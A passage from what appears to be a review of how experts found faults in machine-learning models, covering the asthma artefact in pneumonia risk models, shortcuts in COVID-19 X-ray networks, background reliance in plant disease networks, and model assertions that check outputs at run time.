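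None of the reported practices involved writing down domain rules and checking a network against them. The closest was probably one participant's use of Checklist, if that means the library for testing how language models behave. The participant found its documentation full of jargon.

The same participant described finding a fault that no training curve would have shown. A network that identified names was especially inaccurate on names that sounded as if they came from one ethnic group. The participant knew that the network should work equally well for everyone, so they found more data with such names and retrained it. If they wrote that requirement down as a rule, with a set of test names for each group, a colleague could repeat the check on the next version.

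## Faults found in medical, vision and scientific models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the fault or wrote the true rule themselves. The faults in this section arose unintentionally from real data. People found them because they knew enough about medicine, plants or traffic to see that a model was wrong.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers from several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, meaning that they gave a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor 86% of the time. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features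 and turns the sum into a probability, reached 0.77, and guessing gives 0.5.

The researchers also tried a program that learns readable rules. One of its rules was

HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x).

This contradicts medical knowledge, because asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous, but it described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

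The domain rule and the behaviour rule describe different effects of asthma. Asthma raises the risk of death if treatment is held fixed, but lowers it if doctors respond to asthma as they normally do. A hospital that used the lower risk estimate to decide which patients to send home would withdraw the care that had made the risk low. Testing on held-out patients could not reveal the problem, because they had received the same care.

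Caruana and colleagues are certain that the neural networks had also learned this pattern, though they do not report an intervention on the asthma feature to confirm it. They could have repaired the networks, for example by removing the asthma feature or retraining without these patients, but they rejected them because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and a network would recommend sending them home. They used logistic regression instead. It had the same fault, but they could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

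Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a more accurate kind of readable model:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ_j f_j(x_j) + Σ_{i≠j} f_ij(x_i, x_j).

E[y] is the probability of death, g converts it to log-odds, and β₀ is a constant. Each f_j is a curve that shows how one feature changes the risk, and each f_ij is a heatmap for a pair of features. The model has 46 features and ten pairs, few enough for an expert to look at every term. On 4,352 held-out patients, its AUC was 0.858, and logistic regression's was 0.843. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model lost little accuracy.

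Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that the earlier project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the old neural network had also learned the chest-pain pattern, which nobody noticed because the rule-learning program had not found it. The curve for heart rate was odd because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The dataset apparently used 0 for every normal rate.

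An expert can repair the readable model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it. Caruana and colleagues report no test of the edited model. Most of the held-out patients with asthma probably had intensive care, so a corrected model might well score worse on them. A good test would need data on what happens when hospitals send such patients home, which no ethical experiment could collect. The expert therefore knows which way to correct the model but not by how much. Removing the asthma column and retraining may not be enough, since the data also include wheezing.

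### Chest X-rays for COVID-19

In 2020, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks relied on. The domain rule is that a radiologist looks for the disease in the lungs, and that the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side has no bearing on the diagnosis.

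The earlier teams had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label and could serve as a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues assembled a version of this data with 408 positive images from scientific papers and other online sources, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. They also assembled a second collection from one region of Spain, though its positive and negative images still came from separate archives.

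DeGrave and colleagues tested networks trained on either collection, using held-out images from that collection and images from the other. The AUC was above 0.99 within the same collection in both cases, but fell to 0.76 and 0.70 on the other collection. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department, announced that accuracy had fallen by half, which is roughly right only if the drop is measured relative to 0.5, the AUC for guessing.

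Such a drop can have other causes, such as unusually clear cases of the disease in the images from scientific papers. But the gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and simpler models did no better.

Heatmaps suggested that the networks were using the left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, as well as the lungs. Since heatmaps can mislead, the researchers tested two of these suspicions by altering images. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the predicted probability from about one in a million to almost one half. The reported p-value implies that only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. In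 another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in the positive images, and the log-odds rose by about 6.5. These results come from individual images, so they show that markers and posture could strongly affect the network's output, but not how often they changed a diagnosis.

The researchers also trained a different type of network to redraw negative images to pass for positive ones. This network made the lungs cloudier, as the disease does, but it often changed the markers and image borders too. The data therefore contained both genuine signs of the disease and shortcuts.

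Testing at an outside hospital may not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' posture differed in similar ways in both collections, so a network could use posture in either. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. An older study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, shows how much an image's source can reveal: ranking patients only by the pneumonia rate of their hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861 on combined test images from two systems.

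DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting images the way the network will receive them in use, and predicting the severity of visible signs instead of a yes-or-no label, but they did not test a repair. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) tested one for nine other diagnoses and reports that training with more detailed annotations could significantly improve performance on outside images. By contrast, adding training images from another source considerably lowered performance on the original hospital's images for four of the nine.

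More recent networks still do worse on images from collections they weren't trained on. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained several designs on each of four public collections. The best network for each collection had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.94 on held-out images from that collection, but did significantly worse on the others. The drop alone does not prove that the networks used shortcuts, because hospitals also differ in their patients and in how they label images.

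### Sugar beet leaves on agar

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to distinguish healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus. The images showed small discs of leaf on agar, a nutrient jelly. Some were in ordinary colour and others were hyperspectral, recording many more wavelengths of light. On the hyperspectral images, the network reached 99% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the two classes.

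The researchers found this suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Heatmaps suggested that the network identified healthy samples by the leaf but infected ones by the agar, even when the spots were clearly visible. Measurements confirmed that the agar around infected leaves reflected light differently.

The agar was a real clue in the laboratory, but plants in a field do not grow on it. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis, and the researchers turned this rule into a mask for each image. They retrained the network with Ross and colleagues' explanation penalty, but applied it to a late layer instead of the pixels.

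They had no test images without the clue, so they made some by replacing the background with a constant value.

| Hyperspectral test images | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

With two classes, a balanced accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, so the original network depended heavily on the agar. The corrected network depended on it less, but its accuracy still fell by 8 and 13 points when the background changed. It may still have used the agar, or it may have been less accurate because it had never trained on flat backgrounds. Neither test measured how well it would diagnose plants in a field.

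The repair worked less well on the ordinary colour pictures. Schramowski and colleagues tried different settings but could not make the colour-picture network ignore the background completely. They found that the corrected hyperspectral network mainly used light outside the visible range, which colour pictures do not record. A penalty on the wrong features can correct a network only if the data also contain the right ones.

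### Rules that run alongside a model

The biologist's rule changed how one network was trained. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) instead write rules as short programs, called model assertions, that can check every output while a model is running. Each assertion takes the model's inputs and outputs and returns zero if it finds nothing wrong, or a larger number for a more serious problem. Like the density rule for the lake-temperature networks, it needs no correct labels.

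If a network detects a car in the first and third frames of a video but not in the second, it has probably missed the car, because cars don't vanish for a single frame. Kang and colleagues wrote six rules like this, each in fewer than 25 lines of code plus some shared functions. For each rule, they inspected 50 randomly chosen cases it flagged and counted how many were real model errors.

| Rule | Alarms that were real errors |
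|---|---|
| A vehicle should not vanish briefly and return | 96% |
| A vehicle should not appear only for a moment | 88% |
| Three vehicles should not overlap heavily | 100% |
| A camera and a laser scanner should detect the same vehicles | 98% |
| A face that stays in place during a TV news scene should keep the same identity, gender and hair colour | 100% |
| A heart-rhythm diagnosis should not change and change back within 30 seconds | 100% |

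Even with all 50 alarms correct, the true precision could be only about 94%. The TV footage also came from programmes already known to cause problems, so precision might be lower on ordinary footage.

A rule can have high precision and still miss most errors. If 5% of video frames contain an error, and a rule flags 1% of frames and 96% of those frames do contain an error, the rule finds less than a fifth of the errors. Kang and colleagues' main results do not include the share of errors that their rules found, but they show that the rules caught some errors that the video network made with high confidence. A monitor that checks only uncertain predictions would have missed these.

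Some rules can also supply a correction. When a car vanishes for one frame, a program can work out its position from the frames before and after. Kang and colleagues retrained the video network without new human labels on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the vanishing rule. The network's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects and placing boxes around them, rose from 34.4 to 49.9. The same approach raised the score of a network for self-driving cars from 10.6 to 14.1 and the accuracy of the heart-rhythm network from 70.7% to 72.1%.

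The video network had been trained on still photographs of many kinds of objects, so some of its large gain may have come from training on footage of this street. Retraining it on 1,000 random frames, labelled with its own predictions, would have helped separate the effect of the footage from that of the rule. Kang and colleagues made a similar comparison only for frames with correct labels. In that comparison, the network reached a score of 62 with 40% fewer labels when the rules were used to choose which frames to label than when frames were chosen at random.

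Rules of this kind would not have caught the fault in the COVID-19 networks, because a network that relies on the left and right markers can give steady, plausible answers that contradict nothing else in its output. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover biased training data.

### When the rule came after the fault

Most of the rules came from people who had already seen the fault. Kang and colleagues noticed vehicles flickering while developing a video system, then wrote a rule against it. The biologist ruled out the background after looking at the heatmaps. Medical knowledge about asthma was older than the pneumonia models, but Caruana and colleagues do not describe anyone listing it beforehand as something to check. These cases are therefore stronger evidence that experts recognise a fault when they see it than that rules written in advance would find it.

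The heart-rhythm rule is a partial exception because it is based on a 2010 European guideline that requires at least 30 seconds of signal for a diagnosis. Even so, Kang and colleagues' contacts had already noticed that the predictions switched too quickly. The guideline is also a diagnostic convention, and does not imply that a heart can't change rhythm in less than 30 seconds.

Such cases also don't show how often a search for faults succeeds. A team that finds no violations has little reason to publish, so readers mostly learn about searches that found something. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* is unusual in reporting both outcomes. The researchers built networks that each detect one type of shortcut, confirmed that they worked, and ran them on four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. One collection had shortcuts in the sharpness and contrast of its images.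 The other three, which medical professionals had curated, had none of the types tested.

Checking the data in this way can prevent a fault before anyone trains a network. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents software that summarises large collections of X-rays and picks out images for people to review. But it can't show whether rules written in advance would catch faults in a network that a hospital already uses. None of the medical or plant networks described here was in routine use. The closest case is the TV news project, where a research group was already using the models' output to study media bias and looked for errors by hand.

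Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model would suit a stricter trial. Before seeing the model's curves, one group of doctors could write down whether each of the 46 features should raise or lower the risk of death if treatment stayed the same. A second group could look for faults by reading the curves without such a list. The organisers would then publish every disagreement between the doctors and the model, and the number of features on which they agreed.
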